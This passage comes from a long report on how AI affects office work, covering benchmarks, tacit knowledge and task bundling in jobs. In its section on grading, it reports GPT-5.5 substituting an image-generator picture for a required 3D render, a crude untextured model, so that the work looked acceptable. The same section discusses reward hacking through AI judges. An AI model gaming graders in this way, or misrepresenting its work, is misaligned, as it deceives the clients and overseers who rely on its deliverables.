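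More checking helps less when a model misjudges what matters most. Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, and the model included so much information that the chart's point was unclear. Epoch's designer produced a simple one. In November the models struggled to pick out the key findings from their own research. KWBench includes a sales summary that lists six enthusiastic contacts at a customer, none of them from procurement, legal or security. An experienced salesperson would see that the buying process has not started. A model that doesn't know those departments should be on the list would not notice the problem by rereading the summary.

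### Why polished work gets past a grader

A funder might ask the grants officer from the exposure example for a progress report two months early and copy in its auditor. The officer would guess that the funder was worried about the spending and deal with that first. A model might instead write an accurate, well-organised report on what the project has achieved. If nine of ten marking criteria covered accuracy, structure and tone, and the tenth covered the funder's worry, the model's report would score 90%, but zero under Maloo's gate.

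His results show the same effect on a large scale. Answers that failed the gate still met about half of the other criteria, so a marker who averaged the scores would have given them respectable marks. The usual checks don't help either, because the figures add up and the sources are real. Maloo argues that this is why badly framed analyses pass internal review and influence decisions. Mazeika and colleagues first assessed the freelance projects with detailed checklists, but switched to an overall judgement after finding that a deliverable could satisfy the checklists and still fall short of professional standards.

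AI graders are easier to fool. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opens both deliverables and assesses whether a client would accept the AI's. The center tuned the judge to agree with human evaluators on earlier models, then tested it on two new ones.

| Model | Accepted by human evaluators | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
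| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The AI judge ranked models in roughly the right order but overrated the newest ones by a factor of two to three. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to build a 3D model of a redesigned bathroom and produce a realistic picture from it. It built a crude, untextured model and made an attractive picture with an image generator instead. A grader can only discover this by opening the 3D file in the right program, which AI judges do badly. Hong found in November that models also preferred their own output to better human work.

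Developers now also use such judges in training. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that reports and presentations have no simple test of correctness, so Beam's developers had an AI judge inspect the finished documents and reward good ones. If the judge mistakes polish for quality, the model learns to produce polish. The developers say that using a judge changed how they guarded against *reward hacking*, in which a model learns to raise its score without improving the work.

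### The work of deciding what the brief should be

Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks state the full context in the request, whereas in real work it often takes effort to find out what the task is. The models did worse when the researchers removed some of the context. The researchers also left out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge, proprietary software or communication between people.

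The freelance projects have a similar gap, although they come from real commissions. The freelancers supplied the briefs after finishing the jobs, and the researchers asked them for anything missing. The researchers also excluded work that requires talking to the client. When a model receives a project, someone has already settled what the client wanted and which files matter. KWBench leaves more to the model, but someone has still decided that a memo or a plan is needed.

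This omission matters more in some occupations than in others. A translator receives the source text, which settles most of what the translation has to say, so a test with a written brief covers a large part of the job. A management consultant may spend the first weeks of a project finding out that the client has asked the wrong question, and such a test leaves that work out. This fits Levanon's argument that a job's prospects depend on how completely someone can specify its output in advance. The tests mostly don't measure whether models can help write a brief, for instance by questioning the client.

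Choosing tasks that are easy to mark has a similar effect. *Agents' Last Exam* requires tasks to be judged on something measurable in the finished product, even when they have no exact answer. This makes marking reliable, but it favours work whose purpose somebody has already defined.

### How quickly the scores are rising

The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026. Part of the rise comes from better tools. The July agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticised their work. Fable 5 could also spend up to $150 on each project, against $30 for the agents at launch. If it had spent the full amount every time, each accepted project would have cost about $950, more than the average freelance price of $633. But firms can buy the same tools, so they can benefit from the gain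 too.

Measured progress is fastest in software. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluation group METR tracks a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which would increase it roughly tenfold in a year. METR also found that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

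The 27-hour horizon in software does not carry over to other office work, where the same model may still fail at a one-hour task. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that models were no less likely to succeed at those that had taken a person longer. The models finished some long coding and digital art jobs in minutes but failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

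Some of the weaknesses described above may already be shrinking. The Center for AI Safety blamed the failures of AI judges on agents' poor handling of professional software. OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on a test of computer use, against 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and takes about half as long per task. Several models are also now stronger than the one that scored 27.9% on KWBench. Progress in judgement looks less even. If Epoch marked both rounds the same way, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points between October and November while OpenAI's gained none.

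For employers, whether an agent's work reaches an acceptable standard matters more than its average score. An agent that meets 65% or 82% of the criteria still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so its score can rise for some time before anyone hands over the task. Epoch has removed one task, making a basic chart, from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one on the first try. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step.

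## Tacit knowledge: what models learn from examples and what they miss

An old argument holds that tacit knowledge, which people use without putting it into words, protects experts from machines:

1. Experts know more than they can tell.
2. A machine can do only what somebody has told it to do, step by step.
3. So a machine cannot do the parts of an expert's work that the expert cannot explain.

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in 1966 that thoroughly learning the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. The economist David Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, applied this idea to computers and named it "Polanyi's paradox". To program a computer to write a persuasive paragraph, or even to crack an egg on the edge of a bowl, a programmer would need to set out every step, which nobody can do. Recognising a chair is just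 as hard to reduce to rules. A program that looks for legs, a seat and a back will miss chairs without backs, but if the back is optional, it will also accept tables.

AI developers ran into this problem for much of the 1980s. They built *expert systems* by interviewing specialists and turning the answers into rules of the form "if this, then that". The systems worked in some narrow fields but failed as a general method. Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, explains that the rules held only the shallowest layer of what the specialists knew.

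### Learning from examples instead of instructions

The claim that machines need step-by-step instructions is no longer true. In 2014, Autor described machine learning as an "end-run" around the paradox. Given enough labelled pictures, a program can work out which features make an object likely to be a chair, without anyone defining a chair for it. He found the results inconsistent, and reported that computer scientists disagreed about whether such programs would ever handle the rare but important exceptions. Since then, language models have made persuasive paragraphs common and easy to produce. Cheng attributes their success to storing knowledge in a vast set of numbers that all act together and that nobody needs to be able to read.

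Cheng also claims that a model's valuable abilities are exactly the ones that no set of readable rules could capture. He reasons that such a set would be an expert system, and expert systems are weaker than language models. But the old expert systems contained only what specialists managed to state in interviews, so their failure doesn't show that a longer or better set of rules would fail too.

The argument that tacit knowledge protects workers must therefore rest on the weaker premise that a machine can learn only what appears in its examples. Under that premise, tacit knowledge protects a worker when nobody has recorded the work, or when the record leaves out what the worker was responding to.

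### How an assistant spread good agents' habits

In customer support by text chat, the chat logs record nearly all of the work, because most of it is conversation. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025) studied 5,172 support agents for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents with and without it. The assistant, built on OpenAI's early GPT-3 model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could edit or ignore.

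Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved by 30%. Agents with two months' experience who had the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The most skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

Several findings suggest that the assistant passed on the habits of good agents. Low-skilled agents began to write more like high-skilled ones. When software faults cut off the suggestions, agents still worked faster than they had before the assistant arrived, especially those who had followed it closely, so they had learned something and not just copied. The gains were largest for moderately rare problems, which agents had seldom practised but which appeared often enough in the training data for the assistant to learn from. When there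 were too few examples, the assistant might offer no suggestion.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues did not observe wages or hiring. They point out that a firm could respond by hiring more novices or by trying to replace its agents altogether. They also report that the best agents followed the suggestions more and more, even though this made their conversations slightly worse, and so contributed fewer solutions of their own for future models to learn from.

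In a randomised test, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave some of its after-sales agents a similar tool, which it had developed in 2023, to diagnose customers' problems and propose solutions (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). These agents worked faster and received better ratings. However, the tool had no significant effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, so it did not make the solutions detectably better. This may be because the company's procedures were already fairly standard.

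As in the earlier study, the weakest agents gained the most. Among the fifth of agents with the best previous ratings, those who used the assistant got lower ratings and more repeat contacts. Agents handled several chats at once, and top agents who used the assistant spent longer away from each chat and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues suggest that it disrupted a routine that was working well, which could happen even if its advice was good. They also describe the agents as relatively junior, so the result is weak evidence about people with decades of experience. Both assistants use old models, and a current one might help the best agents more.

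### Can a model explain what experts cannot?

The support assistant suggested replies without stating any general rules. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, tested whether a model could also put experts' unspoken methods into words. They showed OpenAI's GPT-4o records of 320 maths lessons for young children, each ending with a pupil's mistake, a novice tutor's reply and the reply an expert would have given. Asked to extract the experts' way of thinking, the model produced an eight-step guide, with steps such as acknowledging the pupil's effort, asking probing questions and checking that the pupil has understood.

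For comparison, they used a three-step guide that other researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors, then recruited people with no experience of tutoring maths. They gave each person one of the guides or none, and asked them to reply to five mistakes. GPT-4o scored 456 people's replies from 0 to 10 for how useful and how caring they were. The table shows how far the novices' average score fell below the experts'.

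| Guide the novices received | Points below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Written by GPT-4o without seeing any lessons | 0.48 |
| Based on interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Written by GPT-4o from the lessons | −0.09 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.7 points, but the difference between the last two rows is statistically significant. This supports Polanyi, because the experts' replies contained something useful that the experts had not told the interviewers.

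The experts had left out something fairly simple, though. Novices who used the guide based on lessons wrote more caring replies than those who used the guide based on interviews, but not significantly more useful ones. About 60% of the replies written with the lesson guide opened with praise such as "Great job", while the interview guide mentions encouragement only as one option in a long list. An expert could easily have said "start by praising the effort", so in this case the model mostly identified a habit that the experts took for granted. There is some evidence that it learned more than this. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself, using general tutoring tips from two university websites worked about as well overall as using the lesson guide, but produced less useful replies.

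The scores also have weaknesses. GPT-4o's rankings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors (a correlation of 0.71), but it rated its own unguided replies almost as highly as the experts'. Nobody measured whether pupils learned more. The method also needs a capable model, because guides written by the older Claude 3 Haiku did not improve replies. Cho and colleagues tested only brief training in one subject, and they say the method still needs testing in fields such as negotiation, where experts' behaviour is harder to observe.

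### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins distinguishes three kinds of tacit knowledge, which offer a way to sort what a model might still lack. *Relational* tacit knowledge goes unspoken for ordinary reasons, such as someone keeping a secret or not realising that another person needs to know something. *Somatic* tacit knowledge is bodily skill, such as riding a bicycle. *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and people acquire it by taking part in the group's life. In Collins's example, a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on the standards of the people who eat bread.

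He believes people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that for the foreseeable future nobody can spell out collective knowledge. Most skilled work involves all three, so the division applies to parts of a job, not whole occupations. The table gives invented examples for three jobs.

| Job | Could be told, but isn't | Bodily skill | Learned by taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
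| Editor | This author will withdraw the book if anyone cuts the preface | Hearing where a sentence leaves the reader out of breath | Which kinds of opening readers are now tired of |
| Negotiator | The seller needs the money by June | Keeping silent for just long enough | How low a first offer can be before people in this trade take offence |
| Translator | The client's director hates the usual word for "customer" | Very little on paper; when interpreting, speaking while still listening | Which English loanwords sound natural this year and which sound pretentious |

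### What nobody has passed on

A model may find relational knowledge that leaves traces in emails or drafts it can access, but better models alone will not help where there are no traces. In *Correctness, confidence, and context*, a talk about software engineering, Shaw (2026) argues that the reasons behind decisions leave only a faint "digital shadow" in the records AI learns from. At a 2026 conference, several research teams presented work on using AI to reconstruct the design of software from its code. They mostly recovered the parts and the connections between them, but not the ideas that had led the designers to arrange them that way. Shaw also cites the carmaker Ford, which tried to replace people with AI, lost critical knowledge, and is now trying to hire back senior engineers.

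Employers can often fix this kind of gap cheaply. A translation agency can add the director's dislike to its glossary, and an editor can write a note about the preface, so that the model has the missing information. Knowledge that a worker could explain in a sentence protects the worker only until somebody asks for it.

But people do not always answer. The economist Luis Garicano argues that, in many settings, people refuse to share private information unless there is trust, according to Markus' Academy's *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026). The seller in the table may tell a negotiator about the June deadline after years of fair dealing, but would be foolish to tell a system that might report it to the buyer. Employees also have a reason to say less if they suspect that their explanations will help train a replacement. Garicano does not measure this effect, and some people may find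 it easier to confide in a machine than in a colleague. But the advantage he describes doesn't depend on how capable the model is, since a person can learn a secret only if somebody chooses to reveal it.

A negotiator must also judge whether what the other side reveals is true, but the models in Maloo's salary negotiation accepted the candidate's claims without question.

### What the body notices

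Bodily skill matters less in offices than in workshops, but a model can still miss what a person notices by being present. Shaw visited a chemical company that had moved the monitoring of its plant into a central control room and found that this gave it less control than expected. Experienced operators had noticed new smells or changes in sound as they walked around the plant, and the control room screens didn't show these warning signs.

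Cheng and Collins disagree about why such skills are hard to describe. According to Cheng, Collins holds that the physics of riding a bicycle can be fully explained, but that people cannot calculate fast enough to use it as they ride. Cheng thinks the difficulty is more basic, because everything the body adjusts depends on everything else. He cites an ancient Chinese story about a butcher, Cook Ding. The best angle for Ding's wrist depends on the gap between the bones, which depends on how deep the blade is, which depends on the force he has just used. Cheng concludes that no list of separate rules could capture the skill.

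This dispute matters less for workers' prospects than whether sensors capture the signals. A model that learns from recordings doesn't need the rules, and Cheng notes that robots have made more progress through trial and error and imitation than through programmed rules. Training data probably already reflects an editor's ear for rhythm, because it shows in the finished text. Translating documents takes little bodily skill. A negotiator leaves a record of every pause on a video call but usually not in a meeting room, so people lose some of this protection when they move their work online.

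### Standards that a group keeps changing

Collins expects collective knowledge to resist automation longest. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (Spangher, Huang and colleagues, 2026) directly tests how much of this knowledge people can state. The researchers collected 317 million judgements of 2.8 million texts in seven fields: software, mathematics, law, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour. People had made these judgements in the ordinary course of things, for example by accepting a paper, awarding a prize or voting for a story. The researchers divided the judgements into 42 prediction tasks and built three predictors for each.

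- The *verifiable* predictor uses only programs, for example one that checks whether a change to some software breaks its tests.
- The *articulable* predictor adds criteria stated in words, such as whether a story reads aloud without stumbles, which a language model then applies.
- The *full* predictor also learns directly from the texts and people's verdicts on them.

A predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a text people preferred above one they did not. Guessing scores 0.5. If A is the articulable predictor's score and F is the full predictor's, the share of predictable preference that stated criteria capture is

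(A − 0.5) / (F − 0.5)

On an online forum where people write stories from prompts, A was 0.665 and F was 0.792. Stated criteria therefore captured 0.165 / 0.292, or 57%, of what was predictable about readers' votes. The other 43% is the *articulability gap*.

| What the predictor had to predict | Share that stated criteria captured |
|---|---|
| Stories chosen for best-of lists | All of it |
| Readers' votes for jokes | About 85% |
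| Prizes for research papers | 64% |
| Acceptance of research papers | 61% |
| Citations of research papers | 58% |
| Readers' votes for stories | 57% |

In software, mathematics, law and journalism, stated criteria captured at least 85% overall, although the gap reached 26% on one mathematics task and 28% on one software task. The result for jokes surprised the researchers, who had expected humour to be among the hardest things to explain. Programs alone captured as little as 13% on some tasks.

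Spangher and colleagues tried to close the gap by searching for more criteria, improving the wording of existing ones and using stronger judges, but the gap remained. They do not claim that it measures tacit knowledge itself. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, as Collins's idea of collective knowledge would suggest, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.46 across 28 tasks. Two people compared texts with large and small gaps and found that those with large gaps were often clearly written, ended with a twist or seemed new, which are qualities that people can spot easily but struggle to specify.

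A model that follows a written style guide will miss part of what readers reward. When the articulable and full predictors disagreed about which research paper would be cited most, the full one was right 4.4 times as often. But the full predictor was itself a language model, small by current standards, and it learned much of the unstated part from past verdicts. Being unable to explain good taste therefore does not protect an editor when thousands of readers have voted in public. The full predictor still ranked about one in five pairs of stories in the wrong order, but some of those errors must come from luck or personal taste, which no human editor could predict either.

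Past verdicts are less useful when the standard changes. Spangher and colleagues borrow an example from Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch: writing a genuine love letter. No fixed rule works, because people keep changing what they take as a sign of sincerity. Similarly, if a model learns that readers like a twist at the end and thousands of people use that model to write stories, the twist soon becomes a cliché. An editor who reads the same magazines as the readers may notice this before enough votes have accumulated to retrain the model. None of these studies measured how long that lead lasts, which depends on how often developers update their models.

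Models usually have more evidence of how people use the languages translators work in than of how people negotiate. People keep publishing text in the major languages, so a model can learn that a loanword has become normal, though it has less to learn from in a language with few writers. Most negotiations are private. Even a complete record of one shows only the deal the two sides reached, not whether a bolder first offer would have won a better price or ended the talks.

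Training data has captured much of a translator's tacit skill with words and a good part of an editor's sense of style, because both are visible in published text. It has captured much less of what people say only in confidence, what they notice in a room, and what a group has just begun to find stale. Negotiators rely on this knowledge more than translators do, and a single tacit-knowledge score like Schaal's would obscure that difference. Experienced people also tend to have more of it than juniors, who rely more on manuals, but employers can shrink that advantage by recording more of the work.

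## Why losing tasks need not mean losing the job

Even when an AI model can do a task well enough, an employer who wants to use it has to separate that task from the rest of someone's job. Sometimes this is easy. In other cases, the person who does the rest of the job has to explain so much to the model beforehand and fix so much afterwards that doing the task themselves would have been quicker. Several groups of economists have recently tried to model this problem. They all reject the idea that a job shrinks in proportion to its exposed tasks, but they disagree about what determines what happens to it.

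### Weak and strong bundles

*Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* (Garicano, Li and Wu, 2026) describes a job with two tasks, one of which AI can do. The employer can give the worker AI as an aid and have them keep doing both tasks, or let AI do its task alone and pay a person only for the other. The choice depends on the cost of separating the tasks. In a *weak bundle* the cost is low, so AI takes over its task and the person's job becomes narrower. In a *strong bundle* the cost is high, so AI improves the worker's performance, but a person still delivers the whole service and keeps most of the revenue from it.

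Suppose the grants officer from the exposure example takes ten hours over each application, four to find out what the projects have achieved and six to write it up. If the officer writes with a model's help, the writing takes three hours, so the application takes seven. If the model writes alone, the officer has to brief it on what the projects have achieved and correct whatever it got wrong. If briefing and correcting take one hour, the application takes five, and the charity should separate the tasks. If they take four hours, the application takes eight, and the officer should keep writing with the model's help. The model writes equally well in both cases, so the better choice depends on how long the briefing and correcting take.

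Even in a weak bundle, losing a task need not mean losing jobs. Garicano and colleagues find that AI starts to displace workers there only once demand is so inelastic that lower prices no longer bring in enough extra orders to keep them all employed.

In Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, Garicano explains that some jobs are hard to split into separate tasks, partly because nobody can tell in advance which tasks a customer will need. A call about a software bug may turn into a difficult account problem, and passing the caller back and forth between a machine and a person is expensive. His co-author Yanhui Wu spent time at a Chinese customer service firm that had used its own specialised model for two years. The firm still needed human agents to notice what customers were not saying, and a senior manager explained that splitting off the routine part would mean "frequent switches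 between the AI and human modes".

Shared context also makes tasks harder to separate. A radiologist who has spoken to the patient reads the scan better than one who sees only the image. Finally, an employer can often measure only the joint result. If a model drafts a contract, a lawyer revises it and the client later loses money, it is hard to tell whether the draft or the revision was at fault, and clients and regulators want a person to answer for the whole contract.

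The travel agent's job contained both kinds of bundle. Searching for flights and issuing tickets were easy to separate from the rest of the job, and the number of American travel agents is now more than 60% below its dot-com peak. Those who remain have moved upmarket and charge for planning trips. Average weekly earnings at travel agencies rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025. Garicano concludes that machines took over the weak part of the job and left the strong part. But average earnings would also have risen if mostly lower-paid agents had left.

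Garicano's other example is accounting. Frey and Osborne gave accountants and auditors a 94% probability of computerisation in 2013. The United States now has about 1.6 million of them, and the BLS expects their number to grow by 5% by 2034 and the number of bookkeeping clerks to fall by 6%. According to Silicon Continent, clerks record and reconcile transactions, which software can do separately, whereas an accountant applies tax law to a particular client and signs the audit. This is plausible, but Garicano classified the two jobs after their prospects had diverged, and without an earlier measure of bundle strength it is easy to call a bundle strong because the job survived.

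### When one poor task spoils the rest

In many kinds of work, one bad part ruins the whole. A brilliant legal argument is worth little if the lawyer files it after the deadline. The economist Michael Kremer modeled this in 1993 by multiplying the qualities of tasks instead of adding them. He called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies the theory to a worker dividing a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on each of the others and do them better, which the paper calls the "focus" mechanism.

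A small invented job with four tasks shows how it works. The quality of each task is 4 times the share of the worker's time spent on it, and output is the four qualities multiplied together. A worker who divides the day equally gives each task a quarter of it, so every quality is 1 and output is 1. A machine does any task at a fixed quality, m. If it does k of the tasks, the worker splits the day among the other 4 − k, and

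output = m^k × (4 / (4 − k))^(4 − k)

If the machine does all four, output is m⁴.

| Tasks the machine does | Worker's quality on each remaining task | Output if m = 0.5 | Output if m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 1.19 | 2.37 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 4 | none left | 0.06 | 1 |

The weaker machine is half as good as the worker was, yet using it for one task raises output by 19%, because the worker's quality on the other three rises by a third. Using it for a second task cancels the gain. The stronger machine matches the worker's original quality on every task, so a simple count would put the job's exposure at 100%. But output is highest, at 4, when the worker keeps one or two tasks, and it would fall to 1 if the firm dismissed the worker. Gans and Goldfarb therefore argue that exposure scores, which add tasks up, overstate displacement when tasks depend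 on one another.

The same example shows why a firm may do nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once. Suppose the stronger machine costs 1.4 units' worth of output per task. Automating one task leaves 2.37 − 1.4 = 0.97, slightly worse than not automating. Automating two leaves 4 − 2.8 = 1.2, which is better than either.

A *bottleneck task* is one left to people that limits the quality or quantity of the whole output. Better machines can make the person who does it more valuable. Once the machine's quality, m, is above 1, the best arrangement is for the machine to do three tasks and the worker one, at quality 4. Output is then 4m³ with the worker and m⁴ without, so the worker adds m³(4 − m). That is 3 when m = 1, 16 when m = 2 and 27 when m = 3. It then drops to about 21 at m = 3.5 and to nothing at m = 4, when the machine does the last task as well as a worker who does only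 that. Rising pay is therefore not a reliable sign that a job is safe. In his EIG essay on the last 10% of a job, Gans cautions that wages become harder to predict once full automation is a credible threat.

All of this assumes that extra time keeps improving the work. That is reasonable for a negotiating strategy, but once a clerk has reconciled a bank statement correctly, more time cannot improve it. It also matters whether customers want what the freed time produces. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested in May 2026 that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the other 10%. Gans replies that lawyers freed from routine documents might spend the time on their clients' aims and attract more business, or there might be less legal work and fewer lawyers.

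### Radiologists, ten years after the warning

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training as radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Since then the number of American radiologists has risen by 17%, vacancy rates have come close to record highs, and average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*. Works in Progress' *AI isn't replacing radiologists* gives a lower figure of $520,000 for 2025, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so if these figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real increase was nearer 10%.

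Garicano argues that radiologists keep their jobs because their tasks form a strong bundle. As Coy summarises it in *May Your Job Be Messy*, the radiologist who reads a scan also trains junior doctors and signs the diagnosis. Works in Progress confirms that radiologists spend only a minority of their time on diagnosis, but gives two other reasons as well. Models do worse in hospitals than on standard tests, and most can find only abnormalities that were common in their training data. Regulators and medical insurers have also been reluctant to approve or fully cover AI that reads scans without a doctor.

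West (2025), in *Radiology Automation Does Not Generalize to Other Jobs*, argues that radiologists have kept their jobs mainly because the law bars patients from using AI in place of a human radiologist. If he is right, their experience is weak evidence that editors or market analysts will keep theirs, because clients in those fields are free to use AI instead. Travel agents had no such legal protection, and most of their jobs disappeared.

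The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts the bundle explanation for a different reason. In remarks that the programmer Simon Willison quoted on his blog in 2025, Narayanan wrote that he knew of no identified task at which radiologists still beat AI, although the number of radiologists was growing. His claim about AI's performance conflicts with the account of how models perform in hospitals. He also suspects that "bundles of tasks" is an incomplete description of any job. He thinks most people would deny that their own job could be split into well-defined tasks so that automating each one would automate the whole, and that the idea seems plausible mainly for jobs they don't understand. His objection applies to Gans and Goldfarb's model as much as to exposure scores, because both begin with a list of tasks.

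Radiology shows that a job can last at least a decade after machines start to match people at its best-known task in tests, but not how much of that survival was due to the job combining many tasks.

### Whether the expert tasks stay or go

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both lost routine tasks to computers, but accounting clerks became fewer and better paid, while inventory clerks became more numerous and worse paid. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, explain this difference with a theory that rests on two assumptions. The first is that someone who can do a difficult task can also do easier ones, but not the other way round. The second is that each worker must be able to do every task left in the job. Professionals file their own travel expenses, for example, although the task needs no expertise, because only the traveller knows why the money was spent.

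When automation removes a job's expert tasks, people who did not qualify before can enter, so employment grows and wages fall. When it removes the easy tasks, the remaining work is harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do can earn more.

Autor and Thompson measured expertise from the vocabulary of job descriptions. They treated a word as expert if it is rare in ordinary writing and reveals the field it comes from, as a term from ornithology or plumbing does. They then matched the official task descriptions for 1977 with those for 2018 by similarity of meaning to see which tasks each occupation had lost, kept and gained. Wages fell where an occupation lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, and rose where it lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. Separately, employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them, but losing tasks did not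 in itself lower wages.

Autor and Thompson concede that accounting clerks may have become scarcer for another reason. Their model assumes that demand for an occupation's output grows by a larger percentage than its price falls. If it doesn't, faster clerks may have met the need for accounts, so that firms wanted fewer clerks. The difference matters to the clerks, because employers would then have too many qualified people rather than too few.

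Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey looked for the same pattern in the years around ChatGPT's release, using hundreds of millions of job postings from 39 countries. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), postings fell by 6.1% on average in occupations with many tasks exposed to automation. Pay rose where AI could do the less skilled part of the work, as with a human resources specialist who no longer does the paperwork and concentrates on difficult disputes, but fell where AI could do the specialised part, as with junior software engineers.

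These wage results match Autor and Thompson's theory, and they come from a new technology and many more countries. The fall in postings is harder to interpret, because postings also fall when a firm keeps all its staff but stops recruiting. They fell more in countries with stricter employment protection. The researchers' explanation is that firms unsure what AI will soon be able to do avoid hiring people they could not easily dismiss. If so, part of the 6.1% fall reflects caution about the future rather than work AI has already taken. Postings fell less in countries with better digital infrastructure. If AI were simply replacing people task by task, one would expect the largest falls in the countries best equipped to use it.

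### Where a task comes in the sequence

Whether AI does a task can also depend on the tasks before and after it. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as an ordered series of steps. In its example, a data scientist defines a business question, fetches the data, builds the analysis, drafts a report and presents the findings. AI can do the middle three steps in one run, called a *chain*, and the data scientist checks only the finished report. One check covers the whole chain, so adding a step requires no extra checking. The only drawback is that the chain becomes less likely to succeed.

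Chaining steps together can make it worthwhile to give AI a task that a person does better. Suppose a data scientist's work consists of fetching data, analyzing it and writing a report. Each check of the AI's work takes an hour, however many steps it covers, and the AI repeats the whole chain after a failure. If the AI succeeds 90% of the time at the analysis and 90% at the report, it gets both right 81% of the time, so checking takes 1 ÷ 0.81 = 1.23 hours on average. Fetching the data by hand adds half an hour, for a total of 1.73 hours. The AI succeeds at fetching data only 80% of the time, so if it did that step alone, checking would take 1.25 hours on average, much longer than doing the work by hand. But if it fetches the data as part of the chain, the total is 1 ÷ (0.8 × 0.81) = 1.54 hours, so the firm should have AI do all three steps.

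If the AI succeeded at fetching data less than about 71% of the time, the person should keep the step. Improving from 60% to 70% would change nothing, but a slightly larger improvement would shift the step to the AI. Reliability matters even more in long chains. A chain of ten steps succeeds about a third of the time if each step is 90% reliable, and nine times out of ten if each is 99% reliable.

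Two jobs with the same exposure score can fare differently if the exposed steps are next to each other in one and scattered in the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Demirer and colleagues compared lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer does the background research, slides and examples in one block before the class, so AI can do them together. A tutor does similar work but keeps returning to the pupil to diagnose what they have misunderstood, so AI can't do those steps together.

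Demirer and colleagues tested these predictions by combining Eloundou's exposure ratings with Anthropic's records of what people use Claude for. They took the order of steps from a catalogue of business processes compiled by practitioners and, because it doesn't cover every occupation, also had a language model put O\*NET's tasks in order. The steps that AI did came in unbroken runs far more often than chance would produce. Similar steps were more likely to go to AI in workflows where it also did the neighbouring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, AI did fewer of those steps where they were more scattered. Neighbouring steps often resemble each other, which could produce runs even if grouping steps didn't reduce checking. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because AI's use for similar steps varied with whether it did the neighbouring ones.

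The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the data scientist will notice a failure anywhere in the chain by checking only the report. Graders in the benchmark tests often passed polished work that contained a fault, and the data scientist could easily miss that the AI had fetched the wrong year's data if the report were well written.

### Who gets the tasks that are left

When AI takes over some of a job's tasks, the employer has to decide what to do with the rest. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, explains the boundaries between jobs as a balance of two costs. A job's wage depends on its most expert task, so an employer who gives a surgeon the filing pays a surgeon's wage for it. But an employer who gives the filing to someone else pays for that person to reconstruct what the surgeon already knows. Automation tends to split a job if the machine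 works through standard interfaces, but it can broaden the job if running the machine requires context that only the worker has.

Gans uses radiology again in his essay for EIG. Suppose a radiologist classifies images and advises other doctors, while a technical colleague looks after quality. If AI reads the images, the hospital could create one job that combines advising doctors with supervising the software, or it could have a senior clinician who only advises and a specialist who only monitors the AI. A skill that hardly mattered before, such as spotting when a model has started to drift, may become the one the hospital pays for.

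Project postings on the freelance marketplace Upwork offer some evidence on what employers choose. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and Upwork, compares ordinary postings with AI-related ones, which ask for AI skills or tools or for someone to improve AI output. The AI-related postings contained only slightly more tasks. But even among projects with similar numbers of tasks, they combined tasks that clients had seldom requested together before generative AI. Their fixed budgets were about 52% higher than those of other postings in the same category and month. Workers' own habits are changing in a similar way. Among work-related ChatGPT messages about a particular occupation's activities, 43.5% concern an occupation other than the user's.

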